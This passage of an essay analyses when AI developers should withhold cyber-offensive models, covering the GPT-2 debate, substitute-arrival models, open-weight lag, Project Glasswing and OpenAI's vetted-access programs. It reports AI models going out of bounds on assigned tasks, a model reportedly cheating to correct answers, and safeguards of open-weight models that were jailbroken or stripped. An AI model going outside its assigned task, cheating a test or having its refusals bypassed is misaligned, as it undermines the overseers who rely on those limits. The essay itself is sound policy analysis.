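The delay gave OpenAI limited control because others could replicate GPT-2. More than five groups told the company they had done so, and two master's students at Brown University published their own version to show how easy it was. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, had estimated in February that replication would cost about $100,000 and take at least a couple of months. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. This is some evidence that the original fear was exaggerated, but people who misuse a language model, for example to write fake reviews, have no reason to report it.

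#### Whether it was a false analogy

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticized the phrase "responsible disclosure" within weeks. A researcher who keeps a software flaw secret is giving its maker time to write a patch, but no patch could protect society from believable fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for the full release. The EFF argued that waiting would make things worse, because powerful institutions would build such models anyway while the public learned little about them. It wanted OpenAI to give academics the full model.

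Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, agreed that the analogy was bad but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, they note that people who wanted to publish everything had used the same analogy. The Brown students, for example, compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the usual delay of about one month for disclosing a software flaw. Publishing a flaw often helps defenders more than attackers because there is usually a patch, the patch solves the problem completely, and users get it quickly through updates. If none of this is true of fake text, publishing the model helps attackers and does little for anyone else.

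In 2003, a computer security researcher published a paper showing how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Publishing flaws was normal in computer security, but locksmiths were furious, because the only complete remedy was to replace the locks in buildings around the world.

Shevlane and Dafoe have the better argument about publishing the model. A few samples can show people that convincing fake text exists without giving them a model that produces it. But the EFF was right to object that OpenAI had given a few journalists access to the full model before announcing it, while academics had to take the company's list of risks on trust. OpenAI could have met most of this objection by giving researchers access without publishing the weights, and it later arranged something similar with four research organizations.

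### Whether the comparison works for hacking models

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote before AI models could find software flaws, but their questions apply to such models too. A hacking model turns out to resemble a software flaw in some ways and GPT-2 in others:

| Question | One software flaw | GPT-2 | A hacking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone make a fix? | Yes, the software's maker | Not a good one | Yes, for each flaw it finds |
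| Does the fix end the danger? | Yes, for those who install it | No | Only until someone finds the next flaw |
| How does the fix spread? | Mostly through updates | People have to become more careful about what they read | Through updates, perhaps hundreds at once |
| How much skill does an attacker need? | Often a lot, unless there is a ready-made exploit | Little | Little, if the model also writes the exploit |

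The first and third rows support the analogy. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing could use their early access to Mythos Preview to fix flaws, as Mozilla did with Firefox. The EFF's main complaint about GPT-2, that nobody could use the delay to fix anything, does not apply here.

The analogy fails in the second row. Publishing a patched flaw gives attackers one fact that gets less useful every day, whereas releasing a hacking model lets them keep finding new flaws, and no patch can remove that ability.

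How much this matters depends on how many flaws there are to find. If a given model can detect only a few in a product, defenders who have the model first can fix nearly all of them, leaving little for attackers who get it later. If there are thousands, each side will mostly find different ones, and the defenders' repairs will hardly hinder the attackers. RAND's evidence doesn't settle which is the case because, as Ablon points out in her slides, a low rediscovery rate could mean that flaws are plentiful or that they are hard to find.

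A developer could measure how much independent searches with its model overlap by having two teams search the same software separately and compare the flaws they find. If half of the flaws the second team found were also on the first team's list, fixing everything on the first list would remove about half of the flaws an attacker with the same model would find. That would still be too little, because an attacker who could have found 100 flaws would have about 50 left and may need only one or two. But the overlap should rise as defenders keep searching. A sensible condition for release would be that new searches of the most important software find almost no serious flaws that defenders have not already fixed.

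This would give a withheld model something like the deadline in coordinated disclosure. The condition could cover only one model at a time, because the next model will find flaws that this one missed, and programmers add new flaws every day. It would also leave out software that nobody thought to search, such as a program a hospital wrote for its own use.

The fourth row concerns who gains most. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are skilled enough to use some knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. For a technical paper about a flaw, this zone is fairly small. A model that finds the flaw, writes the exploit and runs it extends the zone to people with almost no skill. SATAN did the same on a smaller scale, but its unskilled users could only look for holes that already had a fix.

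Hacking models also make coordinated disclosure harder. Kaminsky could ask for 30 days of silence after the patches because it took a skilled person to work out the flaw from the patch. GPT-6.2 Astra wrote working attacks on recently disclosed browser flaws in more than half of its attempts, and a model with that ability may need only hours to turn a patch into an exploit. Organizations that took 59 days to install the patch for EternalBlue would have little chance of patching in time. Developers who use a model to find hundreds of flaws therefore have to plan how quickly the patches will reach users.

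## Whom withholding delays

A plan to patch software before attackers get a strong hacking model assumes that they don't already have one. To test that assumption, a developer has to estimate the marginal risk of a release, which is the harm it adds to what attackers could do anyway. Suppose a gang could break into 50 firms a year with a new model and 40 with the best model it can already download. Releasing the new model adds ten break-ins a year, not 50. Marginal risk also depends on how soon attackers would get a substitute. If the downloadable model won't appear for six months, and the gang can't break in anywhere without one of the two, an immediate release adds 25 break-ins in the first half-year and five in the second. That is 30 of the year's 50, so r in the decision rule is 0.6.

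### Commey's model of who waits longer

Commey compares sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organized criminal groups, with ordinary defenders, such as small firms and the volunteers who maintain free software. In this comparison, each of them gets an adequate substitute at a random time while a developer withholds a model. A substitute is adequate for a particular ability, because a model that is good enough for finding flaws may be useless for breaking into a network.

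Attackers get substitutes at a rate λS and defenders at a rate λD. With a rate of λ a year, the chance of having a substitute by time t is

1 − e^(−λt)

and the average wait is 1/λ years. Each rate is the sum of the rates for several routes. An attacker could build a model, steal one, buy access through an intermediary or wait for another developer to release one. Another route is distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers.

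Commey's baseline assumes that the attackers wait an average of 1.05 years for a substitute (λS = 0.95) and the defenders 1.43 years (λD = 0.70). These values are illustrative, not measured. With them, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders have a substitute after one year.

Proposition 1 is about how long each group has the ability while the developer withholds the model. Commey discounts the future at a rate ρ, so a year with the ability counts for more if it comes sooner. The expected discounted time is

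λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

The discounted time for which a group has the ability rises with its λ, so attackers have it for longer than defenders exactly when λS is greater than λD. With the baseline ρ of 0.35, attackers have it for 2.09 discounted years and defenders for 1.90, out of a possible 2.86.

Proposition 2 is about what an immediate release would add by a chosen date. If q is how useful the ability is to a group, release adds

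q × e^(−λt)

on average, because it makes a difference only to those who would still be waiting. If the ability is equally useful to both groups and q is 1, release adds 0.39 to the average attacker after one year and 0.50 to the average defender. Withholding would then take more from defenders than from the attackers it was aimed at.

This result is fragile. Commey's baseline makes the ability somewhat more useful to attackers (1.10) than to defenders (0.95). With those values, the gains after a year are nearly tied, at 0.43 for attackers and 0.47 for defenders, and for any date in the first seven months release adds more to attackers.

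Proposition 3 is about whether release is better overall than controlled access through a hosted service. In a simplified version of the model, where harm rises in proportion to ability, the case for release always gets stronger as λS rises, because attackers who would soon have a substitute gain less from it. There can be a threshold, above which release is better and below which control is better:

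λS* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

Here θ is the net loss from release if sophisticated attackers could never get a substitute, divided by the harm they would do if they had the ability from the start. If θ is 0.75, the threshold is 1.05 a year, so release is better only if these attackers would find a substitute in less than about 11 months on average. If θ is 0.9, they would have to find one in less than four months on average. If θ is 1 or more, control is better however quickly they find substitutes, and if θ is zero or less, release is always better.

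### Why a fast attacker does not settle the matter

State agencies and organized gangs are not the only attackers. An opportunist with little skill or money can't train a model or steal one, so Commey puts the rate for this group near zero. With equal usefulness, the three groups look like this after a year:

| Group | Rate | Already have a substitute | What release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39 |
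| Ordinary defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunists | About 0 | About 0% | About 1 |

To compare these gains, a developer has to weight them by how much harm or protection each group gets out of the ability. If the two groups of attackers counted equally, release would add 1.39 units of ability for attackers and 0.50 for defenders. The defenders' gain would outweigh the attackers' only if each unit prevented about 2.8 times as much harm as a unit caused when attackers had it. If the developer releases the model's weights openly, it must also take into account that it can't recall the model.

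Commey ran a fuller version of the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access was the best of four policies in 25.3% of the cases where attackers found substitutes slowest and in 12.9% of those where they found them fastest. The amount of opportunistic misuse mattered more. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of the cases with the least opportunistic misuse and in 38.2% of those with the most. These percentages are not probabilities, since they depend on the ranges Commey chose. Controlled access was best in 18.3% of all cases, but in 32.3% when the ranges were wider.

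λS is also fixed in the model, but a developer's own policy can change it. For example, others can distill a model only if they can get answers from it. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond, and the claim is unproven. If it is true, selling access to a strong model speeds up the arrival of strong open-weight models, and withholding it from the public slows their arrival.

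### How long the wait has been

Nobody has measured λS or λD, as Commey acknowledges. Evaluators can measure how long an open-weight model takes to match a closed one. That time is a rough upper limit on the wait for a substitute, because anyone with the right hardware, attacker or defender, can then run the open-weight model.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model tested, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as a closed model released four months earlier, but on longer attacks against simulated networks it only matched one nearly seven months older. AISI considers the result for long attacks weaker evidence because it used few networks. In the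 US, CAISI also found GLM-5.2 four months behind in hacking, and about six months behind in general ability.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, is a more direct test of what Anthropic achieved by withholding Claude Mythos Preview. In mid-August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the model's weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). When Anthropic then tested the model on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026). That difference is small enough to be chance.

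In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts GLM-5.3 further behind, based on an index that the research organization Epoch AI compiles from hacking tests.

| Open-weight model | What the test measured | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
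| GLM-5.2 | General ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking in general (Epoch AI) | The best closed models of early 2026 | 6–7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Building browser exploits (Anthropic) | Claude Mythos Preview | Under 5 months |

Anthropic has an interest in these results because they make a competitor's free model look dangerous and its own caution look wise. But it also had to admit that a model anyone can download had caught up with the one it withheld, which makes its own model look less impressive.

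The lag appears to be longer for whole attacks than for single skills. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but the company had seen closed models start to make the same progress eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, on the 32-step network attack that Mythos Preview had completed in 3 of 10 runs in April. Kimi K3 completed it in 1 of 10 runs and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It also failed to take control of the browser engine in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best models succeeded in about 20.

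If attackers get substitutes mainly from open-weight releases, their waits don't follow the constant rate that Commey assumes. At a constant rate with an average wait of five months, 18% of attackers would have a substitute after one month. If they instead depend on an open-weight release after five months, almost nobody has a substitute before then, and attackers, defenders and opportunists all get it on the same day. Commey's model excludes such common shocks. The rate at which opportunists obtain substitutes is therefore near zero only until a good open-weight model appears. After that, withholding an equally capable model hardly delays opportunists either, provided that they can run the substitute.

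The cost of running an AI model is less of an obstacle to opportunistic hackers than it used to be. Kimi K3's developer recommends at least 64 specialized processors, which few of these hackers own, but they can rent time on a model instead. AISI estimated that one long run against a simulated network would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. In one of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two known flaws into a working exploit for $20.40, with eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a person's attention.

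GLM-5.3's safeguards were not much of an obstacle. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. Anyone with the weights can also alter the model, and Anthropic's researchers weakened its refusals while keeping most of its ordinary ability.

The five-month lag depends on other developers continuing to publish their best weights, and DeepSeek's new policy could lengthen it if its assessments are strict. The closed models have also improved. GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench by September, when GLM-5.3 was still at about 12%. An attacker with GLM-5.3 has a substitute for the Mythos Preview of April but not for the Astra models, so a developer has to reassess for each model whom withholding it would delay. Commey recommends reconsidering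 a release decision whenever new foreign weights appear, running costs fall sharply or someone removes a model's safeguards.

### Whether weaker models could already do what Mythos Preview did

Some people argued that attackers had a substitute long before GLM-5.3. The security company Aisle claimed in June that its own AI system outperformed Mythos in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). SecureWorld claimed in the headline of its *Alert* that GLM-5.2 had "just matched Mythos on bug-finding". If such claims are right, r was already low in April, and Anthropic withheld something that attackers could largely get elsewhere.

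Decent evidence suggests that weaker models can find many of the same kinds of flaw. Two security companies found GLM-5.2 as good as leading American models at finding vulnerabilities, though they compared it with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, not Mythos. In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo found that open-weight models did worse than Claude Opus on harder software, but that a good harness, the ordinary software that gives a model tools and organizes its work, closed most of the gap. A skilled attacker can build a harness, so testing a weak model without one understates what such an attacker could do.

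A replication can also overstate the weaker model's ability. If testers show it only the few lines that contain a known flaw, they have already done the hardest part of the search, which is deciding where to look in millions of lines. Testers also have to count false alarms, because a model that labels everything suspicious will flag every known flaw.

Models may also remember code from their training, a serious problem even in careful tests. Irregular planted flaws in copies of open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used its memory of the original code, which could reveal what the testers had changed. Closed models did this too. A fair replication would use code that neither model had seen, give both the same budget and the whole program, and count only the flaws that each could turn into a working exploit.

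By that last measure, GLM-5.2 was far weaker than Mythos Preview. It scored 24% on ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress, and it stalled at around step 11 of 32 in AISI's network attack. The claims about finding flaws suggest that withholding Mythos Preview deprived attackers of less than the announcement implied. They do not show that withholding it was pointless, since Anthropic did so mainly because of its skill at building exploits.

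An attacker may not need to match the withheld model at finding flaws, because defenders publish their fixes. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 identified flaws in six recent Firefox releases from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. About $1,000 of computing was enough to build an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a web page. If partners in a limited-access program use a withheld model to find flaws, attackers with a weaker model can learn about those flaws from the published fixes.

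### What happened after attackers had a substitute

The release of GLM-5.3 gave some indication of how much harm the delay had prevented. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls arguing that little had visibly changed more than a month after the weights came out, so the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. Lambert expected that a leak would have led to more incidents, but only by accelerating an existing trend. After "Black October", a burst of critical flaws disclosed in widely used software, Lambert still largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it.

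The argument does not account for the repairs that defenders made before GLM-5.3 came out. By then, partners in Project Glasswing had been using Mythos Preview for nearly five months and, according to Fasano and colleagues, had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Attackers who downloaded GLM-5.3 therefore faced software that defenders had partly repaired. In April they would have faced it before those repairs, so a quiet September may mean that withholding worked. The October disclosures do not settle the question, because a disclosed flaw may be one that a defender found in time.

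RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* observes that most documented criminal use of AI so far has involved closed models. This could mean that criminals find open-weight models harder to use or not good enough. But it may also reflect what gets detected, since developers of closed models can watch their customers and publish what they catch, while nobody watches a downloaded copy. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that this privacy is what would make an open-weight model valuable to criminals. On that view, a somewhat weaker model can be a better substitute than its test scores suggest, because an attacker can run it for months without risking a ban.

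Defenders have substitutes too, and sometimes need them even when they have access to a strong hosted model. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face staff used AI to go through more than 17,000 of the agents' recorded actions. They first tried commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. They finished the job with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, as Commey recounts. One incident can't show how often this happens, but it shows that strict safeguards can delay defenders even when they can buy access to a model.

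Z.ai made a broader version of this case when it launched GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report that it argued for giving advanced defensive tools to developers of open-source software and small security teams, not only to the few organizations chosen by developers of closed models. This is a fair complaint about limited access but a weaker argument for publishing weights, because a hosted service with generous terms would have served many of these users without letting any opportunist keep a permanent copy.

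### Leaks and stolen weights

Attackers can also get the withheld model itself. In April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, unauthorized users reached the model through a vendor's computing environment. Every organization with access is another possible way in. If 50 organizations each had an independent 2% chance a year of letting an intruder through, the chance of at least one intrusion in a year would be 64%. A developer that gives more defenders access therefore also raises λS, unless it requires good security from all of them.

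An intruder who reaches a hosted model can use it only until the developer notices and cuts off access. Stealing the weights is much worse, because the thief can keep using the model indefinitely. If the thief publishes the weights, the model becomes an open-weight release that the developer never chose, with no tests of how it behaves without its safeguards and no warning to defenders. Withholding ends at that point, because opportunists now have the model too.

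A state agency that stole the weights would more likely keep them to itself, and the developer might not even know. Withholding would no longer delay that agency but would still delay opportunists and ordinary defenders. Commey calculates that when a state already has an equivalent model, an open release with safeguards is better than control if its yearly benefits, including protection, exceed the yearly cost of added misuse by more than ρ times the one-time loss from making the weights public. If that loss were $1 billion and ρ were 0.35, the benefits would have to exceed the cost of added misuse by more than $350 million a year. Theft by one state is therefore a reason to give defenders more access, but not necessarily a reason to publish the weights.

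How much security a developer needs depends on whom it wants to delay. The RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels by the attackers each should usually stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, Level 2 professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort, and Level 3 criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders. Level 4 should stop standard operations by the world's leading hacking agencies, and Level 5 should stop top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies.

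A developer with Level 2 security that withholds a model keeps it only from people who would not have stolen it. The developer needs Level 3 to keep the model from organized criminals, and a claim to be keeping it from a major state is credible only at Level 4 or 5. Better security also adds less delay if attackers can get the same ability by other routes. If theft accounts for 0.15 of the 0.95 in Commey's baseline, preventing it entirely would lengthen the average attacker's wait only from 1.05 years to 1.25. Security matters most for a model that is far ahead of its rivals, because attackers have nothing comparable to download and stealing the weights may be their quickest way to get the ability.

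## Giving defenders access first

A developer can let defenders use a dangerous model while keeping it from everyone else. A public release would give attackers access at the same time as defenders, while shelving the model would leave defenders with their existing tools. The aim is for defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers with a similar model can use them. Anthropic and OpenAI both tried this approach in 2026, but they chose their defenders differently.

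### Project Glasswing

Anthropic itself chose the members of Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners at the launch on 7 April. Nine were technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, and the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access and could use Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code and open-source code, which anyone can read and reuse.

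Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent the model and $125 per million it wrote. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organizations. It therefore offered up to 25 times as much in free use as in cash. Free use mostly supports finding flaws, while cash can pay the people who fix them.

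Partners were to share what they learned where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. Anthropic follows the usual rules of coordinated disclosure for the flaws it finds itself, publishing the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, after requiring each to meet its security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also predicted that many other developers would have models in the same class as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Three months later, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building browser exploits.

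In October Anthropic moved the members into a larger program that security professionals can apply to join. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for customers on paid plans, with fewer blocked requests for those who qualify. The program's earlier rules required members to let Anthropic keep records of their use.

### Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI took applications from the start. It had launched its Trusted Access for Cyber program in February, and a week after Glasswing began, it announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) explains that individuals can verify their identity automatically, and that approved users get fewer refusals when they do security work. Users willing to prove more about themselves could ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of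 OpenAI's main model trained to refuse less. It could also analyze programs without their source code, which helps defenders study malicious software.

OpenAI first gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited number of vetted security companies, organizations and researchers. It warned that it might restrict use that it could not observe, such as use by customers whose data it does not keep or who reach the model through another company's platform. OpenAI also gave the model to CAISI and AISI to test its abilities and safeguards.

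In August OpenAI divided its Daybreak program into two tiers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Members of Daybreak Blue use general models, with some safeguards still on, to look for flaws, study malware, respond to break-ins and check patches. Daybreak Red also covers authorized attacks, such as breaking into a client's network to show where it is weak.

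OpenAI gave selected Daybreak Red customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated Critical, on 5 November and planned to give the remaining approved Red customers access over the following weeks. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which relays reports by CyberScoop and TechCrunch, describes stricter identity and account checks and more frequent automatic check-ins with OpenAI during risky work. For high-risk tools, OpenAI also accepts connections only from pre-approved network addresses, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*.

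Vetting customers does not ensure that the model stays within its assigned task. In one OpenAI test, GPT-6 Cyber stayed in bounds 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. If GPT-6 Cyber's rate held in practice, 10,000 tasks would still produce about seven violations.

### When a head start is long enough

For a head start to be useful, defenders have to get a fix in place before attackers find a substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone. Commey works out the chance of this in Proposition 5. Defenders deploy fixes at a rate μ, so a fix takes 1/μ years on average. Attackers find substitutes at a rate λ, and the developer releases the model after τ years. The chance that the defenders are first is

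μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey derives this formula by multiplying the rate at which fixes go in at each moment t, μe^(−μt), by the chance that attackers still have no substitute, e^(−λt), and adding up the results over the whole window. The first factor in the formula is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit, and the second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the general release.

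With λ at 0.95 a year, Commey's illustrative value, the chances are:

| Average time to deploy a fix | 3-month window | 1-year window | No general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years (μ = 0.5) | 10% | 26% | 34% |
| 6 months (μ = 2) | 35% | 64% | 68% |
| About 5 months (μ = 2.5, Commey's baseline) | 42% | 70% | 72% |
| 1 month (μ = 12) | 89% | 93% | 93% |

Faster repairs help much more than a longer window. If fixes take six months on average, extending the window from three months to a year raises the chance from 35% to 64%. Cutting the average repair time to one month raises the chance to 89%, even with a three-month window. A developer with money for either should therefore fund faster repairs first.

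The formula describes a single fix, but most defenders have many to make. Suppose a firm has ten flaws to repair, and the fixes proceed independently and take six months each on average. Even without a general release, the chance that the firm finishes all ten fixes before attackers have a substitute is only about 29%.

Commey acknowledges that the formula also leaves out fixes that do not work or are installed unevenly, and leaks from the chosen organizations. Such a leak happened in April, when outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview through a vendor. But the formula ignores defenders outside the program who find their own substitutes during the window, which makes it understate how much protection the public has by its end.

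Another weakness is the assumption that attackers get a substitute at a constant rate λ. If they instead all get one from an open-weight model after five months, and fixes take six months on average, the chance that a fix comes first is 39% with a three-month window and 57% with a five-month window. Holding the model back longer would not raise that chance.

In Commey's full comparison of four release policies, giving defenders access first and releasing the weights later was best in 31.3% of the combinations of assumptions, while publishing the weights immediately with safeguards was best in 43.6%. Giving defenders a head start is therefore not clearly the best policy, even in a model built to include one, although these shares are not probabilities.

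### What the time bought

Anthropic published its first progress report on 22 May, about six weeks after the launch. By then the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had fixed in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. One release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches.

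These companies have paid staff who can change their own code. Progress was much slower in open-source software, where the people in charge are often volunteers. Anthropic searched more than 1,000 such projects itself. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the numbers reported and fixed by 22 May, and Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted again in about early September:

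| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May | Early September |
|---|---|---|
| Found, according to the model | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,545 |
| Fixed | 97 | 202 or 421 |
| Fix installed by users | No count | No count |

Anthropic's list of individual flaws showed 202 as fixed in September, while its summary page gave 421. Even using the higher figure, the number of flaws that maintainers knew about but had not fixed grew from about 1,500 to nearly 1,900, excluding duplicates and reports that Anthropic withdrew. By then, attackers could download GLM-5.3.

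The number of flaws found overstates how much danger remained. Outside experts, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical. Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, found a larger gap among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two severity categories, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Only one of five findings that Mythos reported in curl, a widely used data transfer tool, was a real vulnerability.

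Checking the flaws took most of the time. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, make sure nobody has fixed it already and write a report that the maintainer can use. Maintainers were already struggling with worthless AI-written reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. In 18 cases, maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic told them about it.

Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. This is probably too optimistic as a forecast, because the average covers only finished repairs and so leaves out the slow ones. Only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported by 22 May had patches. Anthropic pointed out that many of its reports were recent and that some maintainers patch without announcing it, but it accepted that it was adding work to an overloaded system.

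Finding more flaws does little good where people cannot keep up with the repairs. In three weeks, companies used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly in their own code. That is several times as many as open-source maintainers had fixed from the Mythos search after five months, although Opus 4.7, the weaker model, probably found easier flaws. Anthropic has since put more into repairs, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces a $35 million fund for organizations that help maintainers. However, the fund provides Claude credits, which volunteers cannot use for living expenses.

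OpenAI tried to reduce the maintainers' work by sending patches along with its findings, though maintainers still have to check that each patch works and breaks nothing else. It used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious flaws in Firefox and to build working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. The Linux search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw. According to The Indian Express, 588 of the Linux flaws were previously unknown, and OpenAI had sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. The Vanguard USA relays a report that the owners had already patched everything, but this seems to conflict with The Indian Express, which reported that Mozilla had only begun releasing fixes.

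Schneier complains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep the details of unpatched flaws secret, but that reason does not apply to totals, such as how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws have been fixed and how many customers have installed the fixes. Without those totals, outsiders cannot tell how much protection the head start has provided.

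### How attackers learn from a patch

An attacker can find the flaw that a patch fixes by comparing the old and new versions of the program, which security researchers call diffing, and then attack machines that still run the old version. Landolt and colleagues report that the time needed to turn a patch into an exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

Patch installation has not sped up to match. Landolt and colleagues cite an average of about 63 days for software companies to deal with a known flaw. If attackers need a day to build an exploit and users need two months to install the patch, most of the danger comes after the patch is released. A program like Glasswing can increase that danger for a while, because attackers can study its hundreds of new patches to find the flaws they fix.

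A head start for defenders therefore has to last until users have installed the patches. Companies that run software on their own servers can install a fix before outsiders have a new version to compare with the old one. Makers of software that runs on other people's machines lack this advantage, as do open-source projects, whose fixes are often public before users receive them.

### How long to wait before the general release

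Landolt and colleagues use game theory to work out when a developer should end defenders' head start. In their game, the developer moves first and chooses how many weeks defenders will have the new AI model to themselves. A defender and an attacker then race to patch or exploit the same flaws. The defender needs four steps to find a flaw and ship a tested patch, which users then install gradually. The attacker needs only two steps to find the flaw and build an exploit, and can also wait for the patch and work backward from it.

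Each step has some chance of success per week, which depends on the AI model that side has. The average wait for a step is one divided by that chance, so adding up the waits gives the average time for the whole path. With the paper's estimates for a single flaw, and leaving aside the route through the patch, the times are:

| Who has which model | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
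|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

If both the attacker and the defender get the better model, both speed up, but the attacker gains more and the defender falls further behind. If only the defender gets it, the defender is ahead on average. If neither side gets it, the attacker still wins.

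In the main version of the model, with two flaws, the best head start for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks, which reduced the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with an immediate public release. Landolt and colleagues also varied their estimates at random for four successive model upgrades, and some head start was better than none in 80% to 95% of the trials.

The case for giving defenders some head start is stronger than the case for 24 weeks. The best length was 12 weeks with one flaw instead of two. It also depends on what each week of delay costs the developer, which nobody outside the company knows. Landolt and colleagues picked a value from the range in which the best length was neither zero nor the maximum. They took their estimates of the chances of success from five simulated experts, all played by GPT-5.1. They also treated every user as patched by day 63, though 63 days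 is the average, so many users take longer.

A bigger problem is that the first model assumes attackers cannot get a substitute during the head start. A 24-week head start from 7 April would have ended on 22 September, and attackers could already download GLM-5.3 by then. Commey's model allows for substitutes but treats repair as one step. A developer needs both models, because the first shows why defenders need extra time and Commey's shows why they may not get it.

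Anthropic waited less than half as long as it should have according to the model. It released Claude Fable 5, a public version of a stronger AI model, nine weeks after Glasswing began. Fable's safeguards were supposed to stop attackers from using its hacking abilities. Defenders keep their head start to the extent that the safeguards work, but it lasted nine weeks against attackers who can break them.

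### Whether AI can repair as well as it attacks

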